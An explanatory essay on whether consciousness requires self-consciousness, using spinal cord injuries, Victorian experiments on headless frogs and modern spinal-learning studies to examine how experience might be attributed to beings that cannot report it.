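# Whether consciousness requires self-consciousness, and how to attribute experience to systems that cannot report it

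## What do the questions mean, and why are they connected?

Philosophers use "experience", or "phenomenal consciousness", for the felt side of mental life, such as the ache of a bruise, the taste of chocolate or the look of a red wall. They have long disputed what a being must be like to have experience, and in particular whether it must be aware of itself. They also dispute what counts as evidence for or against experience in animals, infants, unresponsive patients and detached parts of a nervous system, which cannot tell anyone what they feel, if they feel anything. Spinal cord injuries raise both questions.

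Suppose an accident has severed a man's spinal cord in the middle of his back. He is awake and talks normally, but he cannot lift his legs or stop them from jerking. A doctor pinches his foot where he cannot see it, and the leg pulls up sharply. When the doctor asks what he felt, he says he felt nothing.

The man is imaginary, as he was when Victorian physiologists argued about him, but his withdrawal and his lack of feeling have each been observed in real people. William James (1890), in *The Principles of Psychology*, mentions that paraplegics draw up their legs when someone tickles them. Franz, Heutehaus and colleagues (2023), in *Noxious radiant heat evokes bi-component nociceptive withdrawal reflexes*, applied short pulses of laser heat to the feet and lower legs of fifteen people with spinal cord injuries and twelve people without. Three seconds after each pulse, a tone prompted the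 participant to rate the pain from 0 to 100. The uninjured averaged about 15. The six participants whose injuries were clinically complete, for sensation as well as movement, all gave 0. More than two-thirds of the injured group showed withdrawal reflexes in the leg muscles, but the study does not report those six people's reflexes separately, and it excluded anyone whose cord was visibly torn through on a scan. *Recovery of neuronal and network excitability after spinal cord injury* fills part of the gap by reporting that people who have lost all voluntary movement below the injury do withdraw, but more than 100 milliseconds after the stimulus, compared with 50 to 70 for an uninjured person. So the man would differ from a healthy person in when he moves as well as in what he feels.

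His case raises three questions that are easy to run together.

It is unclear whether the movement is evidence that something felt the pinch, though a man in pain would do the same and the movement serves the purpose that pain seems to serve. James pointed out that an outside observer, who cannot perceive the consciousness that accompanies an act, might be quite unable to tell automatic acts from willed ones. His examples range from an eyelid closing on a cinder, through arms shooting out to break a fall, to a man running for a train, and all three acts fit their purpose equally well. Physiologists faced the same difficulty in a starker form with frogs that wiped acid from their skin after losing their heads. *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein, 2016) explains why the answer mattered so much. Taking such movement as a sign of consciousness means counting the headless frog as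 conscious, but refusing to do so raises the suspicion that consciousness has no effect on what people do either.

The man's denial doesn't settle whether anything felt the pinch, even though he is the best authority on what he feels. His answer depends on the part of his nervous system above the cut, and no signal from the foot reaches it. If something below the cut did feel the pinch, he would still truthfully say that he felt nothing.

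Could a length of spinal cord, which presumably has no sense of being anyone, have an experience? This question is about what experience is, so pinching experiments can't answer it.

### The cord, the brain and the reflex

The spinal cord runs up inside the backbone to the base of the skull, where it widens into the medulla oblongata, or medulla, the lowest part of the brain. Breathing and swallowing depend on the medulla. The midbrain is further up, and in a frog its upper surface forms two swellings called the optic lobes. The cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, sits behind this stem. The cerebral hemispheres are at the top and make up most of a human brain but much less of a frog's. The order matters because injuries and surgery can cut through the brain or cord at different heights, and a body that keeps its medulla can do much that a body with only its cord cannot.

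The neuroscientist François Clarac starts from the dictionary definition of a reflex as an automatic response to a given stimulus after a very short delay. In the withdrawal reflex, a pinch excites nerve endings in the skin. The signal travels up the leg and enters the back of the spinal cord through one set of nerve roots. It passes through at least two connecting nerve cells in the cord's grey matter, then leaves at the front through another set of roots and goes to the muscles that bend the leg. A parallel path quiets the muscles that would straighten it. *Central Pattern Generator for Locomotion* explains that if the stimulus is strong enough, further connections that cross the cord straighten the opposite leg, which helps the animal keep its balance.

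None of this passes through the brain, yet the movements are organized. Thomas Henry Huxley (1870), in *Has a Frog a Soul*, compared the cord to a repeater, a watch that strikes the hour when pushed, because a single simple impulse produces an ordered series of movements. The word "reflex" describes how a movement comes about, not whether anyone feels anything. A cook who touches a hot pan pulls the hand away by reflex and also feels pain, because the signal goes up to the brain as well. The injured man has lost that upward path, but it remains an open question whether all feeling depended on it.

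### Experience, report and marker

A state is an experience if there is something it is like, for the being in question, to be in it. What it is like to taste chocolate, for example, differs from what it is like to remember the taste. "Conscious" often means just this, but it has other uses. A person is conscious when awake and not in a coma. A mouse is conscious of a cat when it perceives the cat, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* notes that we can still ask whether the mouse's perception is itself a conscious state. The argument over the injured man's spinal cord is about experience, since nobody doubts that the cord registers the pinch. *Ten Key Insights into the Use of Spinal Cord fMRI* describes scans of people with complete spinal cord injuries who reported no sensation when researchers warmed or cooled their skin, even though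 their cords responded. The withdrawal reflex already requires activity in the cord, so the scans confirm that a signal arrives but don't help settle whether anything is felt.

A report is a deliberate signal, by word or gesture, that conveys what a subject experiences. The pain ratings in the laser study were reports, but the leg movements were not, even if they looked like a complaint, because nobody made them to convey anything. Without a report, an investigator has to look for markers, which are observable features that make experience more probable without being necessary or sufficient for it. Klein, who calls them "marks", borrows an example from Bertrand Russell. A card in a library catalogue is a good guide to whether the book is on the shelf, even though the card stays in the catalogue when someone borrows the book.

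Vets routinely rely on markers. In *Neurological examination of Pacific harbor seal (Phoca vitulina richardii) pups*, examiners lightly squeezed the pups' flippers with rounded forceps. They counted withdrawal as a reflex, which land mammals keep even when the spinal cord is completely interrupted. They counted turning to look at the forceps as a conscious response. The procedure is sensible, but it assumes that a signal has to reach the brain before an animal can feel it, which is the point in dispute over the injured man.

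The library comparison also has a limit. A librarian who doubts the catalogue can check the shelf, but we can't check a marker of experience so directly. The closest we can come is to ask the being what it experiences, and markers matter most for beings that can't answer.

### Absent, forgotten and unreportable experience

A person may report nothing for several reasons, and the philosopher David Armstrong's example of the absent-minded driver illustrates two of them. A man drives for miles while deep in conversation, then "comes to" and finds that he can recall nothing of the road. He must have been seeing it, or he would have crashed. He may have seen it without any visual experience, or he may have had the experience and forgotten it at once. Either would explain why he has nothing to report.

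Asking the driver during the drive helps with memory, but his answer is weaker evidence of what was going on before the question. A passenger who asks "what colour was that light?" turns the driver's attention to the light, and may bring about the experience that the question was meant to detect.

In other cases the subject remembers the experience, if there is one, but cannot report it. Someone awake but wholly paralysed is in this position, and a new channel, such as a recording of brain activity, might in principle let that person answer. The spinal cord would be a harder case. Huxley (1874), in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, conceded that logic could not refute the view that the severed cord was conscious and merely had no means of making it known. The missing channel is only part of the problem here, because the man whose cord was severed can still remember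 and speak. If the cord feels anything, he never had access to that feeling, so he cannot remember or report it.

Conversely, people can feel pain that seems to be in a part of the body whose signals no longer get through. Three of the six people with complete injuries in the laser study had nerve pain below the injury, which they rated between 5 and 7 out of 10, though heat on the foot caused them no pain. Damage to the nervous system can evidently produce this kind of pain.

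### Three strengths of the self-consciousness requirement

The self-consciousness requirement is the claim that a state is an experience only if its subject is in some way aware of itself or of being in that state. How strong this claim is depends on what kind of awareness it requires.

The most demanding reading requires the subject to be capable of reflection, which means thinking about itself or its own mental states as its own. A patient who describes the pain in her right foot to a doctor is reflecting in this sense, because she is thinking about the pain as well as feeling it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* attributes a requirement of this kind to the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who holds that there is something a creature's experiences are like only if it can conceptualise its own mental states. Carruthers requires only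 the ability, so a person can feel an itch without reflecting on it.

According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious because its subject represents itself as being in that state, whether by a thought or by something more like an inner sense. This need not involve deliberate reflection. The absent-minded driver sees the road while he talks but does not represent himself as seeing it, so on this view his seeing is unconscious. When a child steps towards the kerb and he becomes aware of seeing her, the seeing becomes conscious, even if he does not pause to consider his own mind. Carruthers's view is itself a higher-order theory, so the line between this reading and the more demanding one is not sharp. It depends on how much conceptual skill the representation requires.

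The weakest reading comes from phenomenologists such as Edmund Husserl and Jean-Paul Sartre, who hold that an implicit, pre-reflective self-awareness is part of having any experience. Sartre's example is a man counting cigarettes. He is thinking about the cigarettes, not about himself or about counting. But if someone asks what he is doing, he replies "I am counting" without having to work it out. On this view, the self-awareness is part of the experience itself, and no second state has to observe the first. It follows that every creature with experiences has this self-awareness, including non-human animals.

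First-order theories hold that consciousness does not require self-consciousness. On one such view, a perception is conscious when its fine-grained content is available to guide thought and action, whether or not the creature represents the perception as its own.

### Why an answer to one question constrains the others

The connection is easiest to see in terms of odds. Let *E* stand for "the severed cord feels the pinch" and *M* for "the leg withdraws". By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence,

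$$\frac{P(E\mid M)}{P(\text{not }E\mid M)}=\frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not }E)}\times\frac{P(M\mid E)}{P(M\mid \text{not }E)}$$

The left side is the odds that the cord feels, given that the leg moved. The first term on the right is the odds before anyone observed the leg. The last term is the probability of the movement if the cord feels, divided by its probability if the cord doesn't. The movement is a marker of feeling only if this ratio is greater than one. If the cord's wiring would draw up the leg just as reliably either way, the ratio is one and the movement doesn't change the odds.

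A strong self-consciousness requirement limits the probability of experience before anyone runs an experiment. If experience requires reflection, and a cord cannot reflect, then *P(E)* is zero and stays at zero whatever the leg does. The same is true for many animals, and perhaps for human infants, since some philosophers deny that young children are capable of self-consciousness. But few people are certain of a philosophical theory. Someone who is 80 per cent confident of the reflective requirement, and sure that cords do not reflect, can begin with at most a 20 per cent probability that the cord feels. The lower this starting probability, the stronger the experimental evidence must be to make it likely that the cord feels.

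If consciousness requires only a weak form of self-consciousness, or none, the case stays open and the answer depends on the ratio. The phenomenologists' version of the requirement can't settle the case beforehand, because its only test for self-awareness is the signs of experience itself. Investigators would normally estimate the ratio by comparing cases where experience is known to be present with cases where it is known to be absent, and they usually rely on report to tell which is which. They have no cases sorted this way for the cord. They can use a ratio from intact people, but only by assuming that the movement means the same thing on both sides of the cut.

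Relying on reports also makes it harder to tell whether consciousness requires self-consciousness. Nearly everyone who reports an experience can reflect on their own states, and giving a report often involves doing so. Nearly all reported experiences will therefore involve self-awareness, whether because experience requires it or only because relying on reports selects for it.

The reasoning can also run from cases to theory. Someone who is more confident that a newborn feels pain than that experience requires reflection can count the newborn as evidence against the requirement. A defender of the requirement will answer that this confidence came from watching the newborn cry and pull away, and will ask why those movements are better evidence than the movement of the leg of the man who felt nothing.

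## What can an animal's body do without its brain?

A frog with a severed spinal cord can do much more than a man with the same injury, whose leg pulls away from a pinch and does little else. In 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published experiments on headless frogs, salamanders and eels and on kittens with severed cords, and physiologists argued for decades over whether such animals feel. It is easier to establish what the animals do, as long as one knows where each experimenter cut. Victorian authors often described their frogs only as "decapitated" or "brainless", but a cut slightly too far forward leaves the medulla attached to the body, and the animal then keeps several more abilities. Strictly, a spinal animal is one whose cord is no longer connected to any part of the brain, including the medulla.

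### Pflüger's acid experiment

Pflüger collected several hundred large frogs from the waters around Berlin and worked on them in December and January, when they moved most vigorously after decapitation. He cut through the spine near the level of the arms, below the medulla, so the frogs were true spinal animals. He waited for the exhaustion after the operation to pass, then kept only frogs that drew up their legs and resisted when he tried to straighten them.

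He also had to find the right patch of skin. When he put acid on the outer calf, a headless frog wiped it off sometimes with one foot and sometimes with the other, so a change of foot there would have meant little. Just above the inner side of the knee, the response was constant. The experiment went as follows:

1. He laid a headless frog on its back and put a small drop of acetic acid on that spot.
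2. The frog bent the treated leg, straightened the other, and rubbed the acid off with the top of the toes of the treated leg. Pflüger saw this 40 or 50 times, always in the same form.
3. He cut the lower leg off another headless frog, so that its foot could no longer reach the spot, and put acid in the same place.
4. The stump made the usual wiping motion and missed. The frog's movements became restless. Fairly often it then straightened the treated leg, bent the other one, and wiped the acid away with the sole of the remaining foot. Sometimes it bent the treated thigh far enough to rub the spot against its flank.

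Treating the same patch of skin led to opposite movements. When both feet were present, the treated leg bent and the other straightened, but when one foot was gone, the treated leg straightened and the other bent. Physiologists came to call this kind of movement purposive because it reaches an end and changes its means when the usual means fails. The word leaves open whether the animal intends or feels anything.

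Pflüger recognized that the frog with a stump might make new movements without any change of plan, because the acid it could not remove burned for longer and irritated it more strongly. He therefore put fresh acid repeatedly on the same spot in frogs that had both feet. They kept wiping with the usual foot until the skin was numb. This result weakens the objection, but the two cases still differ, since each successful wipe gave the frogs with both feet some relief that the amputees never got.

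Not every frog found another way to wipe, and Pflüger did not report how many did. When a frog seemed unable to, he sometimes took its remaining foot, pressed it against the treated thigh without touching the acid, and let go. The frog then moved that foot to the acid and wiped. Pflüger may have shown the frog what to do, or moving the leg may have led to the wiping by changing the leg's position and the signals coming from it. He ran no comparison that could separate the two explanations.

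In a simpler version of the experiment, a headless frog wiped acid off the right side of its back with its right foot. If Pflüger had removed the right leg, the frog reached across with its left foot.

Later laboratories simplified the procedure. In the version Klein describes, the experimenter hangs a frog from a hook, touches its thigh with paper soaked in acid, and notes which foot the frog uses to wipe the thigh. After washing the frog and waiting five minutes, the experimenter cuts off that foot and applies the acid again. William Rutherford reported in 1871 that frogs without a medulla still found another way to wipe. Pflüger's instructions had already placed the cut below the medulla, so Rutherford's result is best read as independent confirmation, although Klein presents it as a surprise.

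In early spring, male frogs clasp females and will not let go. Pflüger also cut the spinal cord of a clasping male just below the first vertebra, and it held on. When he dabbed acid on one of its arms, it let go with that arm, wiped it with the hind foot on the same side, and took hold of the female again.

Pflüger also brought flames close to the tails of headless eels and salamanders. The tails bent away, and so did a short piece of tail propped between two pins. He believed that a plain reflex would instead pull the tail towards the burned side, so he gave some eels strychnine, a poison that causes convulsions. Their tails did strike into the flame, often hard enough to put it out. In six kittens two to three weeks old, he removed about a centimetre of spinal cord between the shoulder blades. At first their hind legs and tails thrashed when he brought the lamp near, but after a wait the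 tail bent steadily away from it. Warm-blooded animals can therefore make aimed withdrawals too, though the kittens showed a much smaller range of movements than the frogs.

### Which abilities need which parts

A frog with only its spinal cord left no longer breathes, and it stays on its back if someone lays it there. But Huxley reported in 1870 that if an experimenter holds an acid-treated leg out at a right angle to the body, an unusual position for a frog's leg, the other leg gradually rises into a matching position until it can rub the acid away. When he removed the legs together with only their own segment of cord, they still drew back from an irritant, but he reported no more elaborate movements.

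It is less clear how much of the spinal cord a frog needs for wiping. Huxley's *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* describes a frog with its cord cut across the middle of the body. It wiped acid from its side with the nearer foot and, when someone held that leg, used the other foot. Pflüger found that frogs made poor subjects if he cut at the fourth vertebra and hardly moved if he cut at the fifth or sixth. A frog's cord is short, so a cut that far back probably damages the part that controls the legs. Huxley doesn't say at which vertebra the cord was cut, so the two accounts may not conflict.

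If the medulla remains as well, the frog breathes and can turn itself over. George Henry Lewes, an English critic and physiologist who became Pflüger's main ally in Britain, described such frogs in a passage that Klein quotes. They struggled when he grasped them, and they pushed away the pincers. If he touched a frog's eye lightly, the lid closed. After three or four touches, the frog raised a foreleg to push the irritant aside, and if he persisted, it turned its head away. It never hopped or crawled away, however long he went on.

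These boundaries differ between species. Salamanders without a medulla turned over when Pflüger tickled them with forceps, and even a fragment consisting of two hind legs and a tail rolled off its back. One headless salamander that had kept its medulla got up without evident prompt, walked about three inches, rested for five minutes and walked two more inches.

Jumping seems to need more of the brain. Huxley and Lewes both reported that frogs cannot jump without a cerebellum. With the front two-thirds of the brain gone and the hindmost part in place, Huxley's frog sat upright, jumped or walked when irritated, and swam as well as a whole frog when thrown into water. But Pflüger wrote that frogs go on hopping as long as they have a medulla. And a frog belonging to his contemporary Alfred Volkmann swam without its hemispheres, thalami or cerebellum. It lay still under water for half an hour,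 rose as if to breathe, and later began swimming with no visible prompt. A day later it swam more regularly, so some of the disagreement may come from how long each experimenter waited for the animal to recover.

Frogs that have lost only the front of the brain perform the most impressive feats. When Huxley placed one on his hand and slowly tilted the hand, the frog shifted its forepaws to the edge, climbed as the hand turned, and ended up sitting on the back of it. A frog that has also lost its optic lobes cannot do this. The German physiologist Friedrich Goltz irritated the hind legs of frogs without cerebral hemispheres, and they hopped towards the light from a window, going round a barrier in the way. When he moved the barrier to block that route, they took another. Huxley wrote in 1870 that such a frog can see, but in 1874 he wrote that it sees nothing, though visible objects steer its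 jumps.

These frogs almost never act on their own. They starve with food in front of them, though they swallow what someone puts in their mouths. In *Beiträge zur Lehre von den Functionen der Nervencentren des Frosches*, Goltz (1869) found no voluntary action except after stimulation, and no memory.

In frogs the main results line up as follows:

| Ability | Parts of the nervous system still connected to the body |
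|---|---|
| Pulling a leg away | The segment of cord that serves the legs |
| Wiping off acid, and using the other foot if one is missing | Spinal cord |
| Wiping a leg held at a right angle to the body | Spinal cord |
| Breathing and turning over | Spinal cord and medulla |
| Jumping when irritated | Spinal cord, medulla and cerebellum (Pflüger: medulla enough) |
| Swimming | Spinal cord and hind part of the brain |
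| Balancing on a tilted hand | Everything except the front of the brain |
| Going round an obstacle | Everything except the front of the brain |
| Escaping from an inverted jar | Exact cut uncertain, but more than the cord |

The last row describes the feat that popular writers like best. Goltz put an inverted jar in the path of a frog rising through water. The frog swam back down, out under the rim and up to the surface. Klein calls the frog "decapitated" but doesn't say where it was cut. If swimming requires more than a spinal cord, the cord alone could not have produced the escape.

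A spinal frog wipes at a source of irritation but doesn't flee from it, because a complete cut at the top of the cord leaves the wiping circuits below it but severs the pathway needed for flight. *Functional significance of the ventral and lateral funiculi* reports experiments in which researchers cut frogs' cords partly or completely where the cord meets the medulla. They concluded that the signals for protective flight travel up a tract at the back and side of the cord, and that the centre for the response is apparently in the optic lobes.

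### The slowly heated frog

Goltz thought another of his experiments counted against Pflüger's view. He put a frog without a brain in water and slowly heated the water. The encyclopedia entry *Goltz, Friedrich Leopold* dates the test to 1860 and reports that the frog did not react, which Goltz took to refute the idea of a soul in the spinal cord. In his experiments, an intact frog grew agitated as the water warmed and tried to get out.

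The rate of heating complicates this comparison. In 1872 Heinzmann heated both brainless and intact frogs, sometimes warming the whole animal and sometimes only a leg. The intact frogs also stayed put if the temperature rose slowly enough. Heinzmann raised it by less than a fifth of a degree a minute, whereas Goltz had raised it by nearly four degrees. So a frog's failure to move depends on the rate of heating as well as on the loss of its brain. It is also unclear how much of the brain Goltz removed, because the encyclopedia entry calls his frog both "spinal" and "decerebrated". A decerebrate frog has lost its hemispheres but keeps its brainstem, and a spinal frog has lost both.

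### How a cord aims a movement

The withdrawal reflex needs only a rough direction, since almost any way of bending the leg takes the foot off the pin. Wiping has to be aimed, and spinal frogs can hit irritated spots almost anywhere on the body and legs. A patch of skin on the forelimb moves as the limb reaches forward or lies back, but the same nerve fibres carry the signal in either position.

Write $s$ for the irritated patch of skin and $q_f$ for the joint angles of the forelimb. The position of the target is then some function $x = f(s, q_f)$. To wipe it, the frog needs hindlimb joint angles $q_h$ that bring the foot to the same point:

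$$g(q_h) = f(s, q_f)$$

Nerve endings in the skin supply $s$, and receptors in the muscles and joints supply information about $q_f$. Interneurons, the connecting cells inside the cord, combine the two and excite the motor cells that drive the leg muscles. The hindlimb has more joints than the task requires, so more than one posture usually works, and the circuit must select one.

Fukson, Berkinblit and Feldman (1980), in *The Spinal Frog Takes into Account the Scheme of Its Body during the Wiping Reflex*, tested whether the spinal cord adjusts for limb position. They irritated the skin near the end of a spinal frog's forelimb, electrically or with a chemical, and watched the hindlimb wipe the spot with the forelimb in different positions. The hindlimb first moved to an intermediate posture, which was the same wherever the forelimb was. It then swung to a final posture in which every joint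 except the hip straightened fully and the angle of the hip varied with the forelimb's position.

A fixed link from a patch of skin to a set of muscles would have sent the foot to the same place every time. The experiment also shows how a spinal cord can aim the foot without working out every joint angle anew. If the other joints straighten, aiming is largely a matter of choosing one angle. This makes Huxley's example of the leg at a right angle somewhat easier to explain. The position was new to the frog, but a circuit that always takes limb position as an input may need no new mechanism to handle it.

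The spinal cord prepares a wipe as a different movement from the outset, rather than as a withdrawal with something added at the end. In *Wipe and flexion withdrawal reflexes display different EMG patterns*, Schotland, Lee and Rymer recorded the electrical activity of seven hindlimb muscles in spinal frogs during wipes to two targets and during withdrawal. Both movements begin with the leg bending, but the muscle activity differed before the leg moved.

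Other work suggests that the cord builds its movements from a small stock of parts. Bizzi, Mussa-Ivaldi and Giszter (1991), in *Computations Underlying the Execution of Movement*, stimulated small areas of the frog's spinal cord while they held the ankle at different points and measured the force it exerted. At many sites the forces all pointed towards one place in the leg's range, as if a spring were pulling the ankle there. When they stimulated two such sites together, the resulting force was usually close to the sum of the separate forces:

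$$F_{AB}(x) \approx F_A(x) + F_B(x)$$

Here $x$ is the position of the ankle, and $F_A$ and $F_B$ are the forces from stimulating each site alone. A spinal cord could produce many movements by mixing a few such patterns in different proportions, without storing each movement separately.

The same parts might explain why the frog in Pflüger's experiment switched feet. The acid keeps exciting the cord while the stump swings uselessly, and the excitation could spread to the circuits for the other leg, which already allow for where the irritated skin is. This is conjecture, because Fukson and colleagues studied how one hindlimb adjusts to the position of its target, not how a frog manages when that limb is missing.

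### Can an isolated spinal cord learn?

All of this could come from wiring that was in place before the cut. Learning would require the spinal cord's behaviour to change because of what its earlier movements led to. This is hard to demonstrate because an electric shock can make a leg pull up, stiffen or tire even if the cord learns nothing.

Adrian Horridge avoided this problem by using insects, which have a nerve cord along the belly instead of a spinal cord. In *Learning of Leg Position by the Ventral Nerve Cord in Headless Insects* (1962), he hung headless insects in pairs. Whenever the first animal's leg dropped below a set height, both animals received a shock. The second animal, the yoked control, therefore received the same shocks at the same moments, regardless of its own leg's position. Horridge then tested the two separately, so that each received a shock only when its own leg dropped.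 The animals whose leg position had controlled the shocks in training now received fewer shocks than their partners.

The separate test matters because some animals are more sensitive to shock than others. During training, a sensitive animal can switch the current off before a less sensitive partner has received enough to respond to. That alone could make control over the shock look beneficial. Testing both animals under the same rule makes the comparison much fairer.

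Grau, Barstow and Joynes (1998), in *Instrumental Learning within the Spinal Cord*, applied the method to rats whose spinal cords had been cut in the upper back. An electrode on one hind foot completed a circuit when it touched salt water, so the leg received a shock whenever it hung too low. Over 30 minutes, these rats held the leg up for longer and longer. Their yoked partners, which received the same shocks regardless of their own leg position, did not.

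In the next stage, the researchers let the yoked rats control the shocks, but the rats still failed to learn. Spinal rats that had received no earlier shocks learned normally, so the uncontrollable shocks had impaired the cord's ability to learn. Later experiments in Grau's laboratory showed that six minutes of such shocks could cause this impairment, and that it could last up to two days.

*Two Inhibitory Neuronal Classes Govern Acquisition and Recall of Spinal Sensorimotor Adaptation* (Lavaud et al., 2024) looked for the cells involved, again using pairs of mice with severed spinal cords. When one mouse's hind leg sank too low, both mice received a shock. Within ten minutes that mouse was keeping its leg raised while its yoked partner was not, and the difference was still there the next day.

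The researchers then used genetic methods to disable particular groups of inhibitory neurons, which damp down the activity of other cells. When they disabled a group near the back surface of the spinal cord, the mice did not learn the raised position. Disabling Renshaw cells, which lie towards the front and help regulate the motor cells, did not affect the initial learning, but the mice no longer showed the position a day later. Different cells in the spinal cord therefore support learning the position and retaining it.

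The rats and mice learned to hold one leg higher after shocks that depended directly on that leg's position. These experiments did not test whether a spinal animal could discover a new movement, as Pflüger's amputated frogs appeared to do. Pflüger did not measure whether a frog that had once switched to its other foot would do so faster the next time.

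## Does purposive movement show that the spinal cord feels?

Pflüger was sure that his headless frogs felt the acid. He concluded that the spinal cord is an organ of consciousness in its own right, and that it remains one after a cut separates it from the brain. Klein finds him loose and poetic about what "consciousness" means. Lewes, in *The Physical Basis of Mind* (1877), put the case more exactly, having repeated the acid experiment many times himself. In outline it runs:

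1. An animal that takes up a new means when its usual means fails has chosen, and choice is the mark of sensation and volition.
2. A frog with only a spinal cord, once it has lost the foot it would normally use, often wipes the acid off with the other.
3. So the spinal frog has sensation and volition.
4. The frog has no brain, so its spinal cord must produce them.

Even Huxley, the best-known opponent of this view in Britain, accepted the second step. The quarrel was over the first.

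In an 1858 paper, Lewes named two signs of volition, spontaneity and choice. According to Klein, he gave up spontaneity because frogs without cerebral hemispheres hardly ever act unprompted. But in his 1877 book, Lewes still maintained that headless animals sometimes move of their own accord. He described a frog with an intact brain and a divided spinal cord that stayed in one spot for weeks unless disturbed. He remarked that if the frog had been headless, physiologists would have cited its stillness as proof that spontaneity needs a brain. He also thought the idea of spontaneity was confused, since a "spontaneous" act is only one whose stimulus is inside the body or has gone unnoticed, so his argument had to rely on choice.

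To show that choice is a sign of feeling, Lewes borrowed Pflüger's experiment on a sleeping three-year-old boy. When Pflüger tickled the boy's right nostril, the boy rubbed it with his right hand, and when Pflüger tickled the left, he used his left hand. Pflüger then gently pinned the boy's left arm under a pillow and tickled the left nostril again. The boy tugged at the trapped arm, turned his head away, and finally rubbed the nostril with his right hand. Lewes argued that a waking child does exactly the same and nobody doubts that a waking child feels the tickle, so it would be odd to say that the sleeping child feels nothing. The frog behaves as the sleeping child does, so he concluded that we should say it feels too.

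He admitted that the tickling might have half woken the boy, and replied that nobody could say this of a headless frog. That is true, but it damages his argument, which relied on the sleeping child to connect the waking child to the frog. If the boy had partly woken, he is another case of a waking child and cannot provide that connection.

Lewes also said that he could not conceive of a machine that finds a new method when the old one fails. His example was Kempelen's chess-player, an exhibition piece that seemed to play by clockwork. Any trained physiologist in the audience, he wrote, knew that a human mind must be directing it, because no machine could answer moves that its builder had not foreseen. Chess programs now beat every human player, and machines commonly learn from their failures. We must therefore either credit those machines with sensation, which Lewes would have refused to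 do, or drop his test and allow that the frog's change of foot may be mechanical too.

The Dutch anatomist Schröder van der Kolk had already suggested that the connections between groups of cells allowed any stimulus to set off a range of useful movements, which would look just like voluntary ones. Lewes answered that frogs are too variable for this, since one headless frog does not behave like another, or even like itself in a different season. This variation counts against a fixed path from each patch of skin to each muscle, but a spinal circuit that responds to limb position and continuing irritation would also produce varied movements.

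### Lotze's trained spinal cord

According to Klein, the German philosopher Rudolph Lotze explained the spinal cord's clever behaviour differently. Lotze held that the frog's nervous system learned ways of getting rid of irritants while the frog still had a brain, and that after the operation the cord merely repeats them, as a pianist's fingers run through a practised scale.

The usual reply is that spinal frogs solve problems they could never have faced before. For example, few frogs would have had to wipe a leg held out at a right angle before the experiment.

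This rules out the idea that the cord stores a separate habit for each predicament. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the cord has a general skill, because a general skill works in new cases. Someone who has learned to throw can hit a target at a distance they have never tried before. Lotze may well have been wrong that frogs learn to aim a wipe rather than being born with the ability. But inherited wiring would support his argument equally well, since he needed only some source for the movement other than present feeling.

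Lewes denied that practice turns a felt action into an unfelt one, an answer that would apply even if Lotze was right about training. A carpenter who chats while planing a board has stopped attending to each stroke, but his hands stop when a question really interests him, so his brain must have been overseeing them all along. This is persuasive for the carpenter, but a severed cord has no brain overseeing it, so the example can't show that a habit is still felt after the brain is gone.

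### Lewes's dilemma

Lewes had a more ambitious argument, which Klein calls the mechanist's dilemma. Suppose a physiologist names a behaviour that shows an intact frog has sensation and will. Lewes was confident that he could produce the same behaviour in a headless frog, which would then have to be credited with sensation and will too. If the physiologist instead says that no behaviour is a sign of sensation, the headless frog is no longer a problem, but the physiologist loses the behavioural grounds for thinking that intact frogs, dogs or other people feel.

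Lewes cut a frog's spinal cord about halfway down the back. When he irritated the front of the animal, it crawled off on its forelegs and dragged its hind legs as if they were dead. When he put acid on the hind legs, the rear half tried to crawl while the forelegs lay still, but the hind legs were too weak to pull the body along. Most observers would take the limp hind legs in the first trial as proof that those legs had lost all voluntary power. By the same reasoning, Lewes said, the limp forelegs in the second trial had lost it too. He concluded instead that each segment has its own volitional centre.

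The frog does show that a motionless limb is poor evidence of lost will, since a cut through the connecting path would keep either pair of limbs still while the other moved. This removes an argument against a second centre of volition but doesn't provide one in favour. An opponent who credits the front half with feeling probably does so because it contains the brain.

Each side of the dilemma has a gap. A headless frog cannot match every behaviour of an intact one. It wipes at an irritant but does not flee from it, and frogs go round obstacles only with most of the brain in place. A physiologist could therefore treat fleeing or going round obstacles as the marker of feeling, and attribute feeling to the intact frog but not the headless one. Lewes compared opponents of this sort to a gentleman who insists that gold exists only in Mexico and Peru. Handed a nugget from California, the gentleman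 agrees that it looks like gold and that assayers cannot tell it from gold, but he calls it "auruminium" because of where it was found. The comparison is fair if the physiologist picks fleeing merely because headless frogs can't do it, but not if there is some independent reason to connect feeling more closely with fleeing than with wiping. Nobody in the dispute looked for such a reason.

Those who reject behavioural markers of feeling must rely on anatomy instead. Huxley thought that other vertebrates feel because they have, in a less developed form, the part of the brain on which human consciousness depends. Lewes replied that the same reasoning applies to the spinal cord, since its tissue is more like that of the brain than a reptile's brain is like a man's. This likeness is strong evidence if experience depends on what nervous tissue is made of, but weak evidence if it depends on how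 the cells are arranged and what they do together. Lewes insisted that colours and sounds depend on particular organs and centres, and he gave no good reason why feeling as such should be different.

### Sensibility and consciousness

Lewes's answer, so far as he had one, rests on the word "sensibility". He complained that "consciousness" has a general sense and a special one, and that his opponents switched between them. In the general sense it covers everything felt. In the special sense it means a feeling that we also attend to, so that we feel that we have it. He says he was unconscious of the scratch of his pen while writing one sentence and heard every scratch while writing the next. In his view the scratching affected him both times, but during the first sentence it was too faint compared with everything else for him to pick it out.

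Lewes thought all these cases shared sensibility, a property of the whole central nervous system, brain and cord alike. The process that an outside observer finds in the nerves is, from within, feeling, which he also called "sentience". The animal's organs determine what kind of feeling it is. A spinal cord without eyes or ears has no colours or sounds, and he thought it had few or none of the conditions for pain, pleasure, hope or terror either. So on his account, a frog that wipes acid from its thigh feels something, but probably not pain.

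Lewes therefore rejects the self-consciousness requirement. In his view, a creature can feel without being aware that it feels, and the headless frog has mainly lost the power to attend and discriminate. One of his examples shows how much he was assuming. He called "Johnson" and then "Wilson" to a waiter asleep in a noisy tavern, and the man snored on. When Lewes called "waiter", the man raised his head at once with a sleepy "yessir". Lewes inferred that the first two words must also have produced sensations, because they would have excited the ear just as strongly.

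The waiter's brain must have sorted the words in some way, or it could not have responded to one and ignored the others. But a higher-order theorist would say that he registered "Johnson" without experiencing it, and nothing in the story rules that out. The same doubt applies to sensibility in general. The spinal cord certainly has sensibility if the word means only that nerve centres register stimuli and respond, and Huxley would have agreed. But if it means that the response is felt, Lewes needed to prove that the cord's responses are felt, and he came close to conceding the difficulty when he wrote that calling a sensory mechanism's reaction a sensation was "a question of terms".

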